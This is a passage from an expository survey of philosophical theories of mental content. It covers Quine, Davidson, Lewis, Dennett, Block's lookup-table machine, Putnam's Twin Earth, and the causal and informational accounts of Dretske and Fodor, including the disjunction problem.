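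Schiffer's sentence shows how the two motives are related. Nobody can consistently hold that people have thoughts about things, that physical facts fix everything, and that physical facts could not fix what thoughts are about. Chisholm accepted that people have such thoughts and doubted physicalism. By the 1980s hardly anyone in this debate was willing to do that, so the failure to explain content in physical terms, which had once counted as evidence for a non-physical mind, now counted as evidence that there were no thoughts. The problem had come from dualism, but Fodor, at least, no longer feared dualism itself. When he considered in 1990 what to do if no physical account of content proved possible, he said that "we should stop spending the taxpayer's money" on a science of intentional states, not that we should reconsider dualism. Stich and Laurence thought his conclusion as unwarranted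 as the rest of the alarm over such a failure.

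## Working out beliefs and desires from behaviour or from physical facts (1960 to 1987)

Fodor's condition C concerned one state at a time. Some philosophers had already considered the whole person and asked which facts about someone make one account of everything he believes, desires and means better than another. They imagined an investigator who starts out knowing none of this and has to work it all out together. Quine introduced such an investigator in 1960 to show how little the evidence settles. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis adapted the idea and were more hopeful about the result.

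### Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met before, a task he calls radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test the guess, he asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes when the speaker assents. He even has to guess which native word means "yes".

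Even if the speaker assents to "Gavagai" in just the situations where the linguist would assent to "Rabbit", it doesn't follow that the word refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a second linguist could translate the word as "rabbit part" and fit all the same answers. Pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle which translation is right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, this test assumes a translation of "is the same as". If the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a "yes" fits the second linguist's translation too.

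Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we settle on a theory of nature, we have settled the facts about trees, whereas two linguists who agreed about the whole of nature could still translate differently. In this reply, Quine assumes that only a speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent bear on what the speaker's words mean. A philosopher who thinks the causes of a word's use also matter need not accept the reply.

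In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit". If a translation has the native speakers saying silly things, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers. Neil Wilson had called a maxim of this kind the principle of charity. Quine treated it as a practical guide that could not make one translation the correct one, but Davidson gave it a larger role.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson describes an interpreter who wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true. It might imply that "Es regnet" is true in her language if and only if it is raining. His evidence is which sentences she holds true, and when. But she holds "Es regnet" true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes about the weather, so he has two unknowns and one kind of evidence. Davidson uses charity to fix one of the unknowns. The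 interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that her beliefs are broadly like his own. If she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining around her, he takes her to believe that it is raining, and this gives him a first guess at what the sentence means. He then checks the guess against her other sentences. He may ascribe some false beliefs to her if they make her behaviour easier to understand.

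Colin McGinn objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world could not arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson, however, came to regard this consequence as a merit of his view.

Charity doesn't remove all the indeterminacy. Suppose someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". We can take her to mean green, in which case she is right about emeralds, or blue, in which case she is wrong. Davidson held that either interpretation will do if we use it consistently, and that meaning is no less real for this, just as temperature is no less real because we can measure it in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison seems to understate the problem, because 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, while these two interpretations conflict over whether she has made a mistake.

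### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, restated the problem in a form that bears directly on physicalism. Suppose we know everything about a man named Karl (not the Karl who took a fox for a dog) as a physical system, including how he moves, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From these facts, we have to work out what he believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

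Nobody could carry this out, and Lewis did not mean it as a method. He was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine the other facts. He assumed that Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings supervene on the physical facts, but he also offered an explanation of this. As in his functionalism, everyday generalizations about the mind define the mental words, so Karl's beliefs are whatever beliefs the best-fitting solution ascribes to him. Lewis put these generalizations in the form of six principles, each of which excludes some solutions:

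1. *Charity.* Karl believes and wants what he ought to believe and want, by our lights, after a life like his. This excludes ascribing to him beliefs that nothing in his life has given him reason to hold, even if they are true and we share them.
2. *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements. This excludes a solution on which his arm goes up although, given what he believes and wants, he would do better to keep it down.
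3. *Truthfulness.* Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language and expect the same of each other. If they try to shout "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, this excludes taking it to mean that a rabbit is present.
4. *Generativity.* A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences. This excludes an endless list that assigns meanings to sentences one by one.
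5. *Manifestation.* Karl is normally disposed to say what he believes. This excludes beliefs that he would never voice, unless he has some reason for secrecy or deception.
6. *The triangle principle.* If one of Karl's sentences has the same truth conditions as one of ours, he believes what they express to the same degree whichever sentence we use to report it. This excludes saying that he believes snow is white when we put it in English but doubts it when he puts it in his own words.

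Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using charity and rationalization and treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. He would then use truthfulness and generativity to find out what Karl's sentences mean.

Charity is the hardest of the six for a physicalist to use. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three people with different beliefs and desires would charitably interpret the same woman differently. Lewis partly allowed for this in his refined version of the principle. Karl may disagree with us, as long as some common way of learning from evidence would lead roughly to our beliefs given our lives and to Karl's given his, and similarly for basic values. But our own beliefs and values are still the standard, so a finished physicalist account would have to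 describe them without mental terms too.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought the rules behind Karl's sentences might be open to more than one reading, as with "gavagai". He also thought that sometimes no solution would fit perfectly and several compromises would be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refused to accept that two solutions could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and his only argument for it was the lack of convincing examples.

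### Separating belief from desire

One choice rarely shows what someone believes, because a different belief combined with a different desire would have led to the same choice. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever the probability she gives to rain, multiplied by the value she places on staying dry, exceeds the cost of carrying it, which is 1:

*probability of rain × value of staying dry > 1*

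This morning she takes the umbrella. She may think the probability of rain is 0.5 and value staying dry at 4, or she may think it is 0.25 and value staying dry at 8. In the second case she thinks rain less likely but minds getting wet more. The product of the two numbers is 2 either way. We could give her heavier and heavier umbrellas until she left one at home, but we would learn only that the product is 2.

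A bet can distinguish the two cases. We offer her a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If each dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains, she will pay up to $5 for the ticket in the first case and up to $2.50 in the second. So at a price of $4, she will buy it only if her probability of rain is 0.5. Once we know her probability, we can divide 2 by it to find how much she values staying dry.

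A representation theorem extends this reasoning to a person's preferences as a whole. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. If someone's preferences among possible acts meet certain conditions, she can be represented as always preferring the act with the higher expected value. Only one set of probabilities and one scale of values will represent her this way, apart from the choice of the scale's zero and unit. The conditions are demanding. She must be able to rank any two acts, including impossible ones, such as an act that leaves her soaked by rain on a dry day. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If two acts have the same result in dry weather, that shared result must not affect which she prefers.

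The ticket is no better a test than the umbrella unless we also assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on whether it rains. Suppose the woman thinks the probability of rain is 0.25, but a dollar is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. She will still pay up to $5 for the ticket, because at that price she has a 0.25 chance of gaining $5 at triple value and a 0.75 chance of losing $5 at ordinary value, and 0.25 × 3 × 5 equals 0.75 × 5. She therefore bets exactly like someone whose probability is 0.5 and who values a dollar equally in all weather. Charity might help us choose between these interpretations. If she has read a forecast that gave a 50 per cent chance of rain and has no reason to distrust it, 0.5 is the better guess, though that conclusion depends on her evidence as well as her choices.

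Lewis and Davidson looked to a different theorem, which Ethan Bolker had proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem is enough, because an interpreter who relies on one will either fail to single out the correct interpretation, have a method that does not apply to ordinary people, or need information he cannot have. They note, for instance, that preferring tea to coffee is itself a state with content, so an interpreter who starts from physical facts does not yet know what anyone prefers. The ticket raises the same difficulty, because the woman who takes it is betting on rain only if she believes that it pays when it rains. Jones's trip to the bus terminal likewise makes sense only if he believes it is the railway station. Davidson rejected an earlier method of Frank Ramsey's for the related reason that the subject must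 understand the words used to offer her a gamble.

A theorem of this kind also proves only that we can represent someone as having certain degrees of belief, which she might not actually have. This objection has less force against Lewis than against most people, because he held that a person's beliefs just are those that the best interpretation attributes to her.

### Dennett's intentional stance

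Dennett's account centres on prediction, and he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and facts about what the thing is made of, as when we predict that a pot on a burner will boil. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is the practical way to predict a chess computer's moves when playing against it. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict in this way an intentional system, and he holds that being a believer is just being such a system.

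Critics called this instrumentalism, the view that talk about beliefs is a useful tool but describes nothing real. Dennett had encouraged them by writing of an issue being "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs", in an early passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), and for some years he used the word "instrumentalism" himself. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, he later considered the word "a tactical error" and said that he had always been a sort of realist.

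Dennett (1991) gives the fullest statement of this reply in *Real Patterns*. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us describe real forces, and we can be right or wrong about where it is, even though we couldn't find it by taking the chair apart. To explain what makes a pattern real, he uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter description can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. In Dennett's view, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

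Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Some shapes move across the grid under this rule, and in principle one could build a chess-playing computer out of them, using trillions of cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for White. The second method is much quicker but riskier, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Dennett thinks we use the same method when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

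Dennett also holds that beliefs have causal powers on his account. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. But this does not show how the content of a belief makes a difference inside the person who has it, which is what Dretske wanted.

The reply deals well with the charge that beliefs are fictions. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see, whereas we bet successfully on each other's beliefs all day. But he accepts that, on his view, two different interpretations of a person may both describe real patterns, and no deeper fact need settle which of them gives the person's real beliefs. Many realists would reject this. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and both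 predict her behaviour well over the years. Brown then predicts that she will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Jones can put this down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett declines to say whether his view makes him a realist. Most people would think there was a fact about what Ella wanted, even if nobody could have discovered it.

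### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine to show that two things can be alike in how they behave and would behave, yet differ in whether they think. If so, having a mind is not only a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He began with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block replaced their verdict with a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

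The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined programmers who list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He extended the argument to a robot that looks up its bodily movements in the same way. He concluded that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour involve no intelligence, but not that a thinker must work as we do. He allowed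 that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to build. Block considered an estimate of 10^1500 conversations for an hour's test, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defends the test by arguing that no memorizing machine could pass it. Both may be right, because sensible conversation could be excellent evidence of thought in the actual world even if thought doesn't consist in it.

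Dennett's account seems to imply that the machine has beliefs, since we could predict its replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha. A defender could accept this or say that the account covers only things that could actually exist. Anything of a feasible size that talked sensibly for an hour would have to produce its replies from much less stored information than Block's machine, and so could not work the same way.

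Lewis has more to work with, because the physical facts he starts from include everything inside Karl. But his six principles make little use of these internal facts. They refer to Karl's movements, his speech and the evidence he has encountered, and Block's robot could match Aunt Bertha in all of these. A later revision helps distinguish the two, though it does not mention Block. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) proposed that we interpret a whole kind of creature together, using a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states and preferably identifies particular attitudes with particular parts of those states. If Aunt Bertha believes that it is Tuesday, one state of her brain presumably affects what she says in many conversations. Block's machine has no such state, only a separate entry for each conversation. An interpretivist can therefore deny that the machine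 has beliefs, but only by agreeing with Block that internal organization matters.

Even in this version, Lewis explains the content of a state through the scheme as a whole. He compares people with a mass-produced calculator, in which a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model generally. A defective calculator in the same state therefore has the number in its register too. Similarly, a state of Kate's brain is a belief about Paris if the scheme that makes the best overall sense of people like her assigns it that content. Lewis does not need a further relation between that one state and Paris, but Fodor and others who wanted a reductive theory sought one that would link the two without an interpreter having to work out everything else Kate believes and wants.

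## Theories that ground content in information and causation (1975 to 1990)

Several philosophers thought that a causal relation links a brain state to what it is about. An argument about the meanings of words was one reason to look outside the brain.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argues that a speaker's psychological state does not determine what the speaker's words apply to. He imagines Twin Earth, where people speak English but the liquid they call "water" is XYZ, not H2O. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applies only to H2O and his double's only to XYZ. On his account, a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the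 same liquid as most of what he and his neighbours call "water", and chemical makeup determines whether two samples are the same liquid. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, although nobody could have detected the mistake for another fifty years.

Oscar's own body is mostly water, so his double could not match him molecule for molecule. But the argument does not depend on this example. Putnam also imagines that pots on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum" and which only a metallurgist could tell from real aluminum. In his simplest case, set on Earth, he admits he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and not to beeches. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

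If externalism is right, no description of the brain alone will supply Fodor's condition C. The elm case depends on other speakers who can tell the trees apart, and physicalists could not simply appeal to what those speakers know. The water case was more useful to them because the obvious difference between Oscar and his double is that H2O caused Oscar's experiences of "water" and XYZ caused his double's.

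A critic could reject Putnam's verdict by saying that in 1750 both men used "water" for any clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. This would imply that Oscar would have been right to call XYZ water, and that later chemists changed the word's meaning instead of discovering what it had always applied to.

### Smoke, tree rings and photographs

An effect can carry information about its cause even if no one intends it to. Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, called this natural meaning. It doesn't depend on minds, but it also can't be false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, if Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, then she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing even when she is well.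 Grice explained the meaning of utterances by what speakers intend their hearers to recognise. This didn't help naturalize content, because intentions have content too.

Dennis Stampe, an American philosopher, revived the causal approach in 1977 with an example about photographs. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Stampe suggested that thoughts, too, are about what causes them, but he saw that a thought is not about all of its causes. A blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but the thought would not be about the blow.

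Dennis Stampe proposed that a representation is about what would cause it under "fidelity conditions", when nothing is interfering. A tree normally adds one ring a year, but in a terrible year it may add none, and then the number of rings misrepresents its age. On this view, error results from abnormal conditions.

In 1984 Fodor asked why a state should keep the same content when conditions change. Suppose that in good light only horses cause a certain state in Kate, and that in bad light some cows do too. We could say that the state always means "horse" and is sometimes wrong, or that it means "horse" in good light and "horse or cow" in bad light, and is never wrong. Calling good light normal does not settle which reading is right. Also, a state can have causes that it is not about even when conditions are normal. If someone asks Kate what jockeys ride, the question causes her to think of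 horses, but her thought is not about the question.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske tried to build meaning out of information, using ideas from the mathematical theory that engineers use to measure how much a telephone line can carry. That theory deals with average amounts. Dretske wanted to know what a particular signal tells us, and gave a definition in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats it. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

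*P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.*

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition ensures that the signal adds something. If the driver already knew that there was petrol in the tank, the gauge would not inform her of it.

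The probabilities in Dretske's definition have to reflect laws rather than coincidences. A thermometer in Kate's kitchen reads 22 degrees, and her neighbour's kitchen happens to be 22 degrees too. The reading carries information only about Kate's kitchen, because it would have been different if her kitchen had been colder, but not if her neighbour's had. *Information and Content* notes that Barry Loewer asked how to interpret these probabilities. If they measured how confident someone is, the definition would presuppose belief, so Dretske needs them to be objective features of the world.

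Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 is strict, and Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called it a mistake. Dretske had three reasons for it. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is large (0.91), but not that it is red and large, since the probability of both might be only 0.82. Second, information would be lost as one signal passed it to another. If each link in a chain preserved it with probability 0.91, two links might preserve it with a probability of only about 0.83. Third, a high probability is not enough for knowledge. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, someone who has drawn one without looking does not know that it is red.

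He answered the objection that nothing in real life has a probability of 1 by arguing that we always take some conditions as fixed. The spring in a meter could turn to putty, but engineers ignore this possibility when they interpret the meter's readings. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty even though it is full of air.

Information in this sense, like thought, can be about one property of a thing without being about another that happens to accompany it. If every ball in a shop is plastic, but only by chance, someone's visual state may carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. A thermometer carries information of this kind too, so even a thermometer has what Dretske called traces of mentality. But where two properties are connected by law, a signal that carries information about one also carries information about the other, whereas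 a person can think about one without thinking about the other. And no signal can carry false information, so Dretske still had to explain how a belief could be false.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Suppose that a state of Kate's brain, H, occurs in 99 per cent of her encounters with horses. It also occurs in the 5 per cent of her encounters with cows on dark nights in which she mistakes the cow for a horse. Of every 1,000 encounters, 800 are with horses and 200 are with cows in the dark. The rest of the time the field is empty and H does not occur.

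H therefore occurs 792 times because of horses and 10 times because of cows, and the probability that there is a horse when it occurs is 792/802, or about 0.988. This is less than 1, so H does not carry the information that there is a horse. The probability that there is a horse *or a cow* when H occurs is 1, and it was lower before H occurred, because the field might have been empty. So H does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow. If its content is the information it carries, Kate is right all 802 times, including the 10 times when we would say she mistook a cow for a horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it arises for any theory on which a state means whatever causes it.

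Lowering the required probability to 0.98 would let H carry the information that there is a horse, despite 10 errors. But H would still carry the information that there is a horse or a cow, and with a higher probability. The result would also depend on how many horses live nearby. If Kate moved to a place where 50 of every 1,000 encounters were with horses and 950 were with cows in the dark, about 50 occurrences of H would come from horses and 48 from cows. The probability of a horse given H would fall to 0.51 even though nothing in Kate had changed.

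Dretske's own solution was to distinguish learning from what follows it. A parent shows a child birds and other animals and corrects her until a structure in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. That structure then has the function of carrying this information. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure fails to perform its function, and she has a false belief. Dretske compares this to a map, where a blue patch means water because blue has the function of carrying information about water, even if the mapmaker has put the patch in the wrong place.

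The account requires the structure to have been a perfect indicator during training. Suppose that Kate learned about horses by daylight and that H never occurred in response to a cow. If her teacher had taken her out on a dark night, some cows would have caused H during training too. Dretske cannot dismiss this case as merely hypothetical, since he used the same sort of consideration to determine which kitchen the thermometer carries information about.

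Dretske also relied on it to explain why a child who learns to recognise water has not learned to recognise oxygen atoms, which are present in every sample. He argued that she would not respond if we tested her with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. By the same test, Kate has learned to recognise horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. We could say that Kate's teacher meant her to learn about horses, but this would explain the content of her thought by the content of the teacher's.

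In *Covariance II* and the chapter after it, Robert Cummins adds that people seem to learn without ever becoming perfect at telling things apart, so there may be no learning periods of the kind Dretske requires. Dretske's account also does not cover innate representations. Dretske later relied more on the functions of inner states, which brought him closer to theories based on biology.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

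Fodor thought it a mistake to look for circumstances in which only horses cause thoughts of horses. A thought of hay or a picture of a saddle can make Kate think of a horse, and she has made no error. So he proposed to tell the cause that fixes content from the others by how the causes depend on one another. On the theory that he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, H means "horse" if the following conditions hold:

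1. *It is a law that horses cause H.* Like the laws of geology, this one has exceptions. Kate may be asleep.
2. *Anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, and not the other way round.* If horses did not cause H, cows in the dark would not either. But if cows in the dark did not cause H, horses still would.
3. *The dependence holds at a single time.* It does not matter which connection came first.
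4. *Horses have actually caused some occurrences of H.* Fodor added this condition later.

Kate's case seems to satisfy all four. Cows cause H only because, in the dark, they look to her like horses. If seeing a horse no longer caused H, seeing a cow that looked like one wouldn't either. But if she bought a torch, cows would stop causing H and horses would still cause it. H therefore means "horse", and the cow in the dark causes a false belief. The proportions no longer matter, so the result would be the same if H occurred for half of all cows, or if she moved to the place with hardly any horses.

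The theory also excludes "horse or cow" as the content of H. If horses stopped causing H, the law that horses or cows cause H would no longer hold. But that law could also fail because cows stopped causing H, while horses went on causing it. The thought of hay is like the cow in that it makes Kate think of horses only because she can think of horses in other ways. Unlike mistaking a cow for a horse, though, thinking of horses because of hay is not an error.

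The third condition deals with cases of learning. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation does not mean food. Cummins offers a harder example. In a tribe where every child must learn to catch a mouse for a potion, mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One of the children, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. She would not have learned to respond to shrews if the tribe had not needed mice, and she would not respond to mice if she had not practised on shrews. Neither connection is more basic, but she is plainly trying to learn about mice. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count. Cummins finds this ad hoc. The reply also seems to imply that Broomhilda is thinking about mice-or-shrews, unless something in her present dispositions favours mice.

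### Does the dependence run the right way?

Fodor's theory relies on a claim about what would happen if horses did not cause H, but the answer depends on how we imagine this. Horses cause H by looking a certain way to Kate, and a cow in the dark causes it by looking the same way. If that look no longer caused H, neither horses nor cows would cause it, as Fodor says. But if a disease changed the appearance of every horse, horses would stop causing H and cows in the dark would still cause it. To get Fodor's result, we have to assume that the look stops causing H when we ask about horses, and that cows stop having the look when we ask about cows. Cummins admits that this does not refute the theory, but he thinks that if we have to choose the assumptions this carefully, the theory no longer explains why H means "horse".

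Fodor had a rule for choosing among such possibilities. In the version Boghossian quotes, a possible world in which only horses cause H must be closer to ours than any in which other things cause H and horses do not. But a world where horses have caught a disfiguring disease seems closer to ours than one where Kate's brain has been rewired.

In a later chapter, *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam looks for words that reverse the dependence. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". Fodor's theory requires that real soldiers would still have this effect even if pretenders did not. But pretenders take care to look like soldiers, so if they stopped causing people to say "soldier", the most likely reason would be that the word meant something else, and then real soldiers would not cause it either. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always see through pretence, though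 nothing as simple as the torch that stops Kate from mistaking cows for horses would give them this ability. Putnam answers that such people would be very different from us, and that to describe what they know we must already credit them with thoughts about soldiers.

Putnam also invents the word "superbillionaire" for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few superbillionaires hide their wealth and avoid the word, none of them causes anyone to use it, but it still refers to them. Fodor could say that his theory covers only words without definitions. Putnam replies that we would have to interpret a language before we could tell which words those were. This reply seems weak, because Fodor was trying to say what fixes a symbol's content, not how an investigator could find out. A symbol in Kate's brain could be built from other symbols whether or not anybody knew it.

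A more general complaint is that the theory tacitly assumes content. Whatever H is chemically, many things could presumably cause it, and it is unclear why a cow should be able to do so only because a horse can. The natural answer is that H means "horse" and Kate takes the cow for a horse, but Fodor can't use this answer, because he needs the dependence to explain what H means. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could cause H directly, even in someone whom no horse could affect. If so, the second condition fails for nearly every brain state. We could restrict the condition to causes that work through the senses, but then it would no longer cover the thought of hay.

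Fodor replied that he needed the dependence to exist but did not need to explain it. He took the same view of the link between protons and physicists' thoughts of them. The link involves a great deal of theory, but only its reliability matters for his purposes, and we can state that it is reliable without mentioning theories or thoughts. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the heat fluid of early chemistry, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition does not mention caloric, but it does not tell us what caloric is. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor cannot confine the discussion to hypothetical cases that meet his conditions.

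Putnam finds another hidden reference to minds in the word "cause". When a pressure cooker explodes, we say that a stuck valve caused it, not the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot, though both were necessary. Which factor we name depends on what interests us, and being interested in something already involves having a thought about it. If the theory instead counted every necessary factor as a cause, its second condition would imply that H means "oxygen". H occurs only if oxygen reaches Kate's brain, so horses would not cause H without oxygen. But even if there were no horses, oxygen would still help cause H whenever something else brought it about.

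Fodor thought that philosophers could legitimately use any notion that geologists use. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to show that content is no more mysterious than erosion, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants a description of the world that doesn't depend on human interests.

### Causes at the wrong distance

Another difficulty is that the theory must say which link in a causal chain a thought is about. When Kate hears a doorbell, the sound carries the information that the bell is ringing. If the bell rings only when someone presses the button, the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing it. Similarly, a horse affects Kate only through light on her retinas. If the retinal pattern stopped causing H, horses would stop causing it too, but if horses changed their appearance, the old pattern could still cause H. The link between horses and H therefore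 seems to depend on the link between the pattern and H, and Fodor's theory implies that Kate is thinking about her own retinas.

Fodor replied that there is no single pattern. Given suitable background beliefs, Kate can detect a horse from a smell, a hoofprint or a distant neigh, so the list of patterns is endless, and an endless list cannot be what a simple symbol means. Boghossian doubts that this reply is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that with so many patterns there may be no basic connection. If one pattern stopped causing H, the others would still connect H to horses, so the connection between H and horses does not depend on any one pattern, and no single pattern's connection to H depends on it.

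Robert Rupert's 1999 theory shows how hard it is to solve both problems. He proposed that a simple symbol for a natural kind refers to whichever kind is most effective at causing it. If H occurs for 99 per cent of horses and only 5 per cent of cows in the dark, it refers to horses however many cows there are. But if horses cause H only through retinal patterns, the patterns must be at least as effective as the horses, so Rupert has to exclude them on the ground that they are not a natural kind. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested 8 basic theories that use only probabilities and 240 combinations of them. Some handled the disjunction problem and some picked out a cause at the right distance, but none did both.

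Boghossian's main objection uses Putnam's example, the word "water". He imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from H2O only in having gravity so strong that no human being could survive in it. We could never tell the two apart, so anything that stopped ABC from causing our thoughts of water would also stop H2O from causing them. Neither causal link depends asymmetrically on the other, so the theory cannot exclude ABC from what "water" means, though most people who accept Putnam's verdict about XYZ would want to exclude it.

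Fodor's fourth condition helps if all the ABC is on Pluto, since then it has never caused any of our thoughts. But Boghossian then supposes that our lakes contain traces of it, so that it has occasionally caused thoughts of water. It still seems to be an impurity and not water, just as iron pyrites is not gold.

The condition also has the drawback that no simple symbol can mean "unicorn". Without it, Fodor could say that a law connects being a unicorn with thoughts of unicorns, even though there are no unicorns for the law to apply to. He can still say that the thought is made up of simpler ones, of a horse and a horn, but Boghossian sees no reason why every concept that applies to nothing must be complex.

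### Content as a matter of use

Causal theories do little to explain the meaning of "not", because negation does not cause anything. They also have trouble distinguishing thoughts about Hesperus from thoughts about Phosphorus, since the same planet causes both. In the 1970s and 1980s, Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed an alternative in which a state's content depends on how the thinker uses it. For example, a symbol "#" means "and" if the thinker is disposed to infer "P" and "Q" from "P # Q", and "P # Q" from "P" and "Q" together. Someone can think that Hesperus is shining without concluding that Phosphorus is, so on this view her two symbols have different uses and therefore different contents. Philosophers call this inferential-role, conceptual-role or functional-role semantics.

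Twin Earth is a problem for this view because a symbol has the same role inside Oscar's head as inside his double's. Harman answered that roles extend into the world and include what causes a thought in perception and what the thought leads people to do. The role of Oscar's symbol then involves H2O. Block proposed in 1986 that content has two components. One is the role inside the head, which Oscar and his double share and which explains why they behave alike. The other is what the symbol refers to, which Block needed a further theory to explain, perhaps a causal one. Block thus gave up on having a single condition C and left open what keeps the two components together, such as what prevents a symbol with the inferential role of "water" from referring to horses.

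The objection that most troubled these theorists concerns holism, the view that the content of any one state depends on all the others. Kate, unlike Ava, believes that horses are dangerous, so when they both see a horse in the lane, only Kate infers that she should keep away. If every inference contributes to content, their thoughts have different contents, and they do not disagree about horses, because there is no single thought that one accepts and the other rejects. Kate could not change her mind about horses either, because deciding that they were safe would give her thought a new content. Psychologists could state no law about people who believe that there is a horse in the lane, because two people would almost never share that belief.

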